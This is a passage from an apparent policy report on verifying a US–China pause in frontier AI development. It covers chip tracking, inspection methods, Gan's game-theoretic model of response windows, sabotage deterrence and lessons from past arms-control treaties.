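| Chip register | Chips that go missing on the way to a data centre | Under a year | Who owns how many chips |
| Location checks | Chips that are not where the owner says | 2–4 years | Rough location |
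| Satellites | Large undeclared sites | Under a year | Little |
| Inspectors and cameras | Missing, extra or rewired chips | Under 2 years | Size and layout of the site |
| Taps and repeated jobs | False entries in the log | Years of development and testing | Only a verdict, unless the security fails |
| Secure processor beside the chip | Banned jobs | 1–2 years, plus about a year to install | Only a verdict, unless the security fails |
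| Security built into the chip | Banned jobs | 3–5 years | Only a verdict, unless the security fails |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, false records | Now | Whatever the staff know |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and sites | Now | Whatever the agencies find |

The methods that countries could use soon are either intrusive or unable to find small violations. Methods that are both discreet and precise need years of work. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. Two governments that were frightened enough could start with inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips, and later replace them with network taps and sealed processors.

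Combining verification methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss 30% of violations, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss less than 3%. But cameras, taps and power meters at declared sites would all miss a secret data centre, so combining them would not help find it. Countries would have to rely on the chip register, informants and intelligence instead. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones.

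### A year of checks on one cluster

Suppose an American company declares a cluster of 20,000 H100s under the draft treaty and says it uses the chips only to run an approved model for customers. Chinese inspectors want to confirm this.

In January, the inspectors check for a false count by comparing the declaration with the factory and shipping records. If the records showed that the company had received 21,000 chips, the inspectors would ask about the 1,000 it had not declared, which could reach the cap within a month.

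The inspectors visit in February. If the company had reported the right number of chips but moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, a random sample of 100 serial numbers from the register would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspectors then install cameras so that the company can't bring the chips back for the next visit and remove them afterwards.

From March, the inspectors check 250 random log entries a month. A banned run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 0.4% of the cluster's capacity for a year. If the company spread the run over the whole year and logged it as ordinary customer requests, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of detecting it within one month and a 95% chance within three, when the run was a quarter finished. This assumes that all entries represent similar amounts of work and that rerunning the computation in a false entry always exposes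 it. If the company instead finished the run in a day and a half, the inspectors would almost certainly find it in their next sample, but the model would already be trained.

Some mismatches will come from chip errors or software bugs rather than cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, starting with small disclosures and ending by determining whether the cause was a fault or cheating. Without such a procedure, the company could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or China could treat real malfunctions as violations.

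In July, the inspectors compare the log with the power meters. Chips logged as idle should use little electricity, so the comparison could expose jobs the company left out. The check is rough, because to rule out a banned run by power use alone, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the computing the cluster could have done that year.

In September the company announces a small update to its model. The inspectors compare the hash of the running model with the hash of the version the testers approved, so they would discover a substitution.

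In November they interview staff, and an engineer says that several colleagues now work at a site that isn't on the list. All the earlier checks except the January one covered only the declared cluster, so they couldn't have revealed a second site. If the chips there predate the register, the January check would have missed them too.

### What engineers have built so far

In the July 2026 letter, employees of AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). No complete system for this exists yet, but engineers have begun to build some of the parts.

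Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from 2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The paper is the builders' own account and doesn't include results. Hostile tests are the most useful kind, because the methods have to work against an owner who wants them to fail.

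Lawfare describes another demonstration, in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how the parties to a check can inspect each other's code. Cankaya also mentions an AI inspector that could use readings such as power and temperature to tell training from ordinary use and to estimate a model's size. None of these projects was a test between rival states.

No one has built the full system of taps and isolated computers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of their tap in a few months. A treaty would need many taps, installed under guard, that both sides had tried and failed to break. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect a state could get around the technical layers until much more research and testing has been done.

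Forecasts of when a complete verification system could be ready are vague. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) estimate that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in late November that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both the US and China will take more research and testing.

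### Research that needs few chips

In a 2026 paper, Scher considers how anyone could check compliance with the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. The paper cites a study of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of those methods, the developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in less than four days. A cluster of eight is well within the draft's limit on undeclared chips, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of this size.

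Small experiments aren't always enough, though, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and some of the most important advances help much more at large scale. Someone who made a discovery on a few hidden chips would eventually want a big cluster to test and use it. Scher therefore recommends examining the code of every training run on monitored chips for methods nobody has seen before. This would stop the discoverer from using the discovery on the largest clusters, although it wouldn't prevent the discovery itself.

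The paper lists 28 possible measures. At companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, AI tools could read all the code and experiment records and alert inspectors only when something looked like banned research. Auditors could work at these companies permanently. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the known compute and methods don't explain, although current tests can't measure capability well enough to prove a violation. Monitoring researchers' computers would be easy, since many employers already do it, but a government could use it to spy on its critics or suppress other research.

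Secret groups are much harder to monitor, and Scher relies mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect them. Their work is easier because few people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Scher also guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in the same proportion, a cap on compute would take at least ten years to weaken as much as it would otherwise weaken in one. That assumption is quite uncertain, since a few talented people might make most of the important discoveries. But the estimate suggests that research limits could be worth having even if inspectors missed some violations.

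Automation could remove this advantage. Scher expects that AI may do much or all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a stolen or copied model, but very few people who might inform on it. A halt that began later could therefore rely less on informants and would depend mainly on finding hidden chips, which is what current methods do worst.

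## When would rivals keep the agreement?

Finding a secret training run helps only if the other country still has time to respond and would rather respond than do nothing. The response window is the time a complying country has to detect and answer a breakout before it loses its position. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the length of this window decides whether two countries can keep a pause going.

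### What a country would gain by cheating

In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop capability research for three years and continue safety research, but either could secretly resume capability research. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs, in arbitrary units.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out, and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
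| Both countries keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

These numbers come from assuming that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and expects half the control unless one side breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. So a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

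Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, cheating becomes a gamble. Suppose inspectors find secret programmes at an average rate of *m* a month, and the response window lasts *w* months. The chance that they find nothing in that time is e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. The cheater then gets the breakout payoff, *T*. If they do find the programme, the rival restarts its own and both countries get the racing payoff, *R*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as the gamble is worth no more than cooperation, *C*:

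e<sup>−*mw*</sup> *T* + (1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>) *R* ≤ *C*.

Solving for *m* gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*.

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The window is initially 12 months long, so inspectors need to average 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months.

That is a low standard, because a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. It is unattractive only because the cheater loses 1.5 if it fails and gains 0.7 if it succeeds. A government that wanted to keep its rival's chance of success down to 10% would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many as it needs to make a breakout unattractive.

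Neither country would pay for that. In the model, monitoring costs each of them 27 × *m*, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so the most they would both pay for is 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. For that amount of monitoring to deter a breakout, the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

Nobody has measured how many findings a month real inspectors would make, but the earlier example of informants allows a rough estimate. If each person again has a 1% chance of informing each year, informants alone would provide 0.032 findings a month once a secret project had about 38 people. A project of ten would yield about a quarter of that.

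### Why time runs out

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so the follower has to close the rest of it with its own, slower research.

During the pause, both countries stay at the same level of capability, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up faster.

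| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than cooperation is worth, even though the leader is as far ahead as on the first day. Inspection standards also go out of date. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

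Some terms would make the agreement last longer.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

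Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. Gan's simulation suggests that it would cut the risk during a three-year pause by about a third. That would lower the assumed 10% risk to 6.8% and raise the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Each country would then be less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half price, the agreement lasts almost to the end. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up.

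The window shrinks only because compute grows, so a limit on new chips, like the one the MIRI draft treaty allows, would slow or stop the shrinking.

### When the rivals are more alike

A follower with as much compute as the leader wouldn't need to copy much. If it started six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could never begin an agreement at Gan's standard cost, but they could at half that cost, because a window of 3.4 months would be enough.

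If the countries are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead from the first day. If even the smallest lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The agreement also never holds if a six-month lead is decisive, but if the cheater needs a 12-month lead, the agreement holds until month 12.4.

By the Epoch AI count cited earlier, the United States has received about seven times as much new compute as China since 2022. Under Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, the leader must start 11.6 months ahead if the follower has equal compute, 4.9 months ahead if it has a quarter as much, and about three and a half months ahead if it has a seventh as much. Real followers do copy, so the leader probably needs a longer head start than the formula gives.

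How long the agreement lasts also depends on how the rivals expect to split control. If the leader expects 55% instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. If the follower expects 55%, the agreement lasts until month 25.7. A leader that wants a long pause may therefore have to offer its rival a generous share.

### What one country can do alone

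Gan also simulated how likely a catastrophe would be as AI advanced from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, a process that takes 18 months at full speed. If both countries race, the chance is 80%. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months.

The follower's cooperation therefore adds very little in the first year. It matters for longer pauses, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, but the two countries can keep pausing if they do it together. In the same simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 7% after a joint pause of two years and 2.3% after three.

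A leader could also slow down on its own without stopping completely. It would have to keep about 0.9% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead indefinitely. If it kept only 0.5% there, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

Some national safety rules could make the world less safe in this model. If there is no follower, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a follower racing, the same cap raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, so the follower catches up with a very capable but less safe system. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole rise in AI capability works better. If the leader keeps 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls to 41%.

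Whether a government would hold back alone depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be. Formulas from Roussel and colleagues give rough thresholds. Suppose two countries are tied, each is fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, and the winner takes all. If its rival pauses, a country prefers to pause too once it considers catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, the country has to consider catastrophe about nine times as bad before it prefers to pause. For a country whose lead is slightly larger than the boost its rival gets by cutting safety, about 1.4 times is enough.

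### Does the danger end when somebody wins?

The lowest risks in Gan's simulation depend on what happens after the first country reaches the top. The main version assumes that the danger then ends everywhere, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to shut down the other project. On that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the other country instead continues until it also reaches the top, the chance is 79%.

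The difference is so large because three quarters of the climb's danger comes in its second half. The follower never finishes that half in the 7% version, but in the 79% version it does, and with less protection, because its safety research goes half as fast as the leader's.

The follower's knowledge of safety can therefore matter as much as the pause itself. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 94% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and both countries then reach the top. The chance would be 62% if the follower did safety research as fast as the leader, and 47% if it kept its own pace but adopted half of the leader's safety discoveries. If an agreement expired when the first country reached the top, much of the danger would still lie ahead, unless that country really could end it.

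### How far to trust these numbers

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control. The 75% chance of catastrophe for the leader's AI at full speed, the follower's six-month lag and its 12-month catch-up time are also judgements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. So month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks as compute grows is more reliable, because it held in every version Gan tried that had a window to begin with.

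The risks in the agreement game are also milder than those in the simulation. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At the start, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart development. Restarting would recover strategic control worth 0.4 but bring a loss of 0.6 from the extra development. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it from cheating. After six months of safety research, the risk from a race is low enough for the threat to work.

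If AI is much less dangerous than that, the agreement fails for the opposite reason. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation has so little benefit that the countries would pay for enough monitoring only in the first few days.

Even when the agreement can hold, both countries racing is still an equilibrium, because each does best by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Abraham and colleagues found the same in their model, even when the shared risk is greater than the reward for coming first. Good monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each country still has to expect the other to cooperate.

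Gan's breakout is also valuable only if a temporary lead is valuable. In one run, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits the full three years. The follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top first, in month 39.6. If all that mattered was who reached the top first, the follower would have had no reason to cheat.

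*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a small lead would be decisive. Very advanced AI might let a country dominate a rival that has today's systems, but not one that is only slightly behind. Military strength may continue to depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build, and a rival could steal the leading model. The paper concludes that the race can be a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, instead of the prisoner's dilemma that Gan assumes. Its payoffs, like Gan's, are illustrative, so the disagreement is about how much a lead of a few months is worth, which nobody has been able to test.

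The game leaves out false alarms and disagreements between inspectors about what they saw. It includes the cost of monitoring but not the risk that inspections could reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare. However, Gan points out that countries that renew an agreement repeatedly have more to lose by cheating than countries that make a one-time agreement.

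### Could a five-year pause hold?

Plan A calls for a five-year pause. In Gan's main example, the agreement fails before the end of the second year, and planning a longer pause doesn't delay the failure. In a version where the climb takes 36 months, the agreement fails around month 19 whether the planned pause is three years or six.

If Gan's equation is extended over five years, the response window shrinks to little more than a month. The two countries would then pay for enough monitoring only if it cost about a sixth of what the paper assumes. But this projection assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would increase it about a thousandfold in five years. Two governments that had stopped frontier development would almost certainly notice construction on that scale, and could agree to limit it.

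The countries in Gan's example also pause much earlier than those in Plan A would, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering rather than when it reaches expert level. At expert level, the same compute produces research ten times as fast, so a breakout could be quicker. A five-year pause would probably need a limit on chips, much cheaper monitoring and a detection deadline that got shorter every year. Gan suggests restarting earlier as an alternative, but that would shorten the pause.

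### Restarting, sanctions and chips

Restarting is the only punishment in Gan's game. It needs no international body, and it lets the complying country try to protect its position. But it also brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Abraham and colleagues studied a harsher version, in which one violation leads both countries to race permanently. The threat works best when AGI still seems far off, because a cheater then loses many years of cooperation. If AGI could arrive in the next round, a cheater may win the race before the punishment has much effect.

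Sanctions could increase the penalty for being caught. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there are few concrete proposals for enforcement that would influence a major power, and that severe economic sanctions are the usual starting point. They think penalties would have to be very strong and perhaps apply even to small violations. Under Gan's formula, if sanctions took another 1.0 from a cheater that inspectors caught, leaving it with nothing, the necessary window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4, and the agreement would last until about month 31. But sanctions take time to do damage, and a country whose breakout succeeded might be powerful enough to ignore them.

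Cutting off a cheater's chips would slow the breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states could block the supply chain for the best AI hardware for months or years. But a cheater would still have the chips it had already installed. In Gan's simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to only 13.3, while halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread lengthens it to 14.9. Better protection of algorithms would therefore delay a follower like this one more than chip controls would.

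### Threatening sabotage

A country that considers a new race too dangerous might prefer to sabotage its rival's AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

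*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* considers sabotage between rivals a possible default if states agree on nothing. It describes escalation from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea, though North Korea still built nuclear weapons.

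Frontier AI is an easier target than most weapons programmes. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most AI companies are also poorly protected against spies. A company could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money and slow it down.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails at several points. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. A rival may miss or misjudge the progress. Sabotage might fail, and a company could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. The target could also threaten to retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons,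 so China might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that using a large fleet of AI systems to develop the next generation without human researchers is a usable red line. They add that a threat can work without an exact limit. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They also say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because its aim is to stop a project before it can do harm.

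That last point partly answers *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)*, which argues that nuclear-style deterrence can't work in an AGI race. In its nuclear comparison, a state with an even chance of destroying its enemy's arsenal would attack only if the gain from winning were at least as great as the damage from retaliation. The loser of an AGI race could not retaliate, so the winner would have no comparable damage to fear. MAIM avoids this problem only if the saboteur acts early enough.

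Acting early requires good intelligence, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's designers admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, points out that MAIM depends on there being a level of progress that rivals can detect and at which an attack would still prevent AI smarter than humans. Abecassis thinks automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years.

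Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a more basic objection. A country would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. With Gan's payoffs, if sabotage ended a breakout and the pause then continued, the cheater would be back at 2.5, less whatever it had spent. If it lost only the extra 0.6 it had spent on development, deterring it would take a window of almost 14 months, which is longer than the countries have even on the first day. Sabotage would have to destroy much more than the secret project to deter as well as a new race does.

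Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue anyway, but argue that it would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. These are reasons to think that sabotage could slow a race, which falls short of the stable deterrence the name implies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deterrence would be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a project do without a large data centre. The threat could also become more dangerous over time. If AI helped companies keep hackers out, governments could carry out the threat only with missiles, and one might fire them because it wrongly believed a rival was training a powerful system. The threat deters only a country that already believes its rivals would carry it out. They still don't reject MAIM, because an uncontrolled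 race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

Writing the threat into a treaty, as the MIRI draft does, would make it less ambiguous, though a country under attack might still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to agreements because states that can already sabotage each other have a reason to accept inspections, which make mistaken attacks less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the same possibility but warn that the hostility could also prevent an agreement.

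Two proposals from RAND would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, to counter the belief that the winner takes all. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less to fear from a breakout, and the rival would have less to gain. In Gan's model, if a successful breakout were worth 2.8 instead of 3.2, a response window of 3.3 months would be enough.

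## What do earlier agreements between rivals show?

The payoffs in Gan's model are guesses, but rivals have accepted limits on other technologies, and it is fairly well documented which of them cheated or withdrew. Five agreements are especially useful comparisons for AI because they limited very different things and relied on very different checks.

### Battleships and missiles

In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their largest warships. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work, as Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). The British Admiralty knew it would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected to hear of any extra battleship.

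The treaty held back the building of battleships for over a decade. But it set no limit on the number of cruisers, so navies built more of those until a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered them too. A cap on training compute could likewise push money into algorithms or whatever else the cap left out. Governments also discussed limits on air forces but never agreed, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Finke notes that several members broke the naval treaty in letter or in spirit before Japan gave notice of leaving. It lapsed at the end of 1936, so even a treaty that is easy to verify can collapse once a member wants to leave.

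The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but capped their long-range missiles in 1972, with satellites as the only official check. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites made the later agreement possible. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more weight to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and weapons. By about 1970, its missiles stood in underground silos, and American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets. If this explanation is right, better sensors may not be enough for AI. Governments would also need rules that make banned work look different from permitted work, such as a requirement to train models and run them for customers in separate buildings.

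Later treaties added inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) and its 2010 successor (New START) cut long-range weapons. Each country told the other where its missiles were, and inspectors made between 10 and 28 visits a year, depending on the treaty, mostly to count and measure. On New START visits, the hosts opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing the design.

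*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found only one accusation of serious secret cheating across these three treaties. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026, at the end of the five-year extension described in CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. The inspections appear to have worked, but they couldn't preserve the treaties when relations broke down.

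Sceptics add that detecting a violation often doesn't lead to action. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the United States is so keen to protect the arms-control process that it hesitates to call out violations and keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF case partly fits this, since the United States left the treaty five years after its public accusation. In Gan's main example, a response window of less than about seven months is too short.

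### Uranium and plutonium

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. They declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors weigh and sample it and install seals and cameras. The inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive kinds, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a theft by the state.

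Baker found no attempt to take a bomb's worth of material from a site under full IAEA safeguards in about 50 years of these inspections. Instead, states that wanted a bomb set up secret sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria did this while inspectors were visiting their declared sites, and the IAEA did not notice. Iraq came close to building a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and outsiders learned this only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

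The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought few states could build them. They also considered wider inspections politically impossible. After Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost anywhere in a country and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. Each state has to accept it separately, and 25 years later many had not.

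Detecting a violation did not always stop a nuclear weapons programme. The first inspectors in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, but diplomacy failed, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks this system, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the strongest precedent for AI. The record suggests that inspectors could track chips accurately at declared data centres, and that a cheater would therefore use undeclared sites. An AI agreement would need the power to search those sites from the start. Iraq's secret programme took years, which left time for luck to help stop it, whereas a hidden cluster of AI chips might need only weeks.

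### Germs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 parties but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992.

A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons, and biotechnology firms have trade secrets they don't want inspectors to see. In 2025 the United States alleged that Russia and North Korea were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia has made the same accusation about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Without inspectors, neither side can prove its accusations or disprove the other's.

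A treaty that banned dangerous AI research without any checks would probably work no better than the Biological Weapons Convention. The number of countries that signed it would be poor evidence of compliance, since the convention's worst known violator was one of its leading members.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set out to end production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nearly every country joined. The protocol barred members from trading these chemicals with nonmembers, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Large chemical companies could sell substitutes, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each country.

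Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can also measure these chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The MIRI draft's ban on large chip clusters outside the coalition would put similar pressure on countries to join. Substitutes would be harder to find. Specialised AI for medicine or science could provide some of what frontier AI promises, but a company that expects to automate most human work will not consider it equivalent. The temptation to cheat is also different, because some might hope to dominate the world with AI, which nobody expected to do with refrigerators.

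### When inspection is too dangerous

Arms control agreements are rare, even though both sides could save money by arming less. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspections that reveal enough to reassure a rival may also reveal enough to help it attack. A deal is possible only if some level of access is high enough to catch cheating but low enough to keep the inspected state safe. Fear of cheating alone can't explain why agreements are rare, since a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

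Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value that the deal creates for the two sides together, *G* is what the cheater gains from the new weapon compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If later payoffs count almost as much as present ones, cheating can be deterred when

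[λ + τ(1 − λ)] *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward the other country can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered and ends the reward. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Suppose *S* is 3, *G* is 20 and *k* is 0.2. If λ is 10%, monitors must detect at least 56% of attempts. If λ rises to 15%, they must detect at least 92%. A technology that lets a cheater succeed quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is more likely to expose other secrets.

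Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections that did not endanger the regime.

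The negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

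### What a rival could learn in a data centre

Satellites could detect the largest data centres without anyone entering them, much as spies kept track of battleships. Counting the chips inside requires a visit, which could reveal the site's layout and weak points. Checking what the chips are doing is the most dangerous step, because the same machines may hold model weights, new algorithms, customers' data and military work. Network taps that release only hashes are meant to let inspectors check computation without seeing this information, just as soft covers let them count warheads without seeing their design.

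A government could move its military work to separate buildings and keep inspectors out of them. That would make the commercial sites safer to inspect, but the rival would wonder about the military ones. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had this weakness. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend the compromise because Iran might have refused anything stricter.

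Their argument also casts doubt on Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that the threat of sabotage would lead states to accept inspections. A government that expects sabotage has a strong reason to keep a rival's inspectors out, as Saddam did. An outside body could inspect for both sides and report only whether they were complying, but each side would have to believe that the other had no spies in it.

### How AI compares

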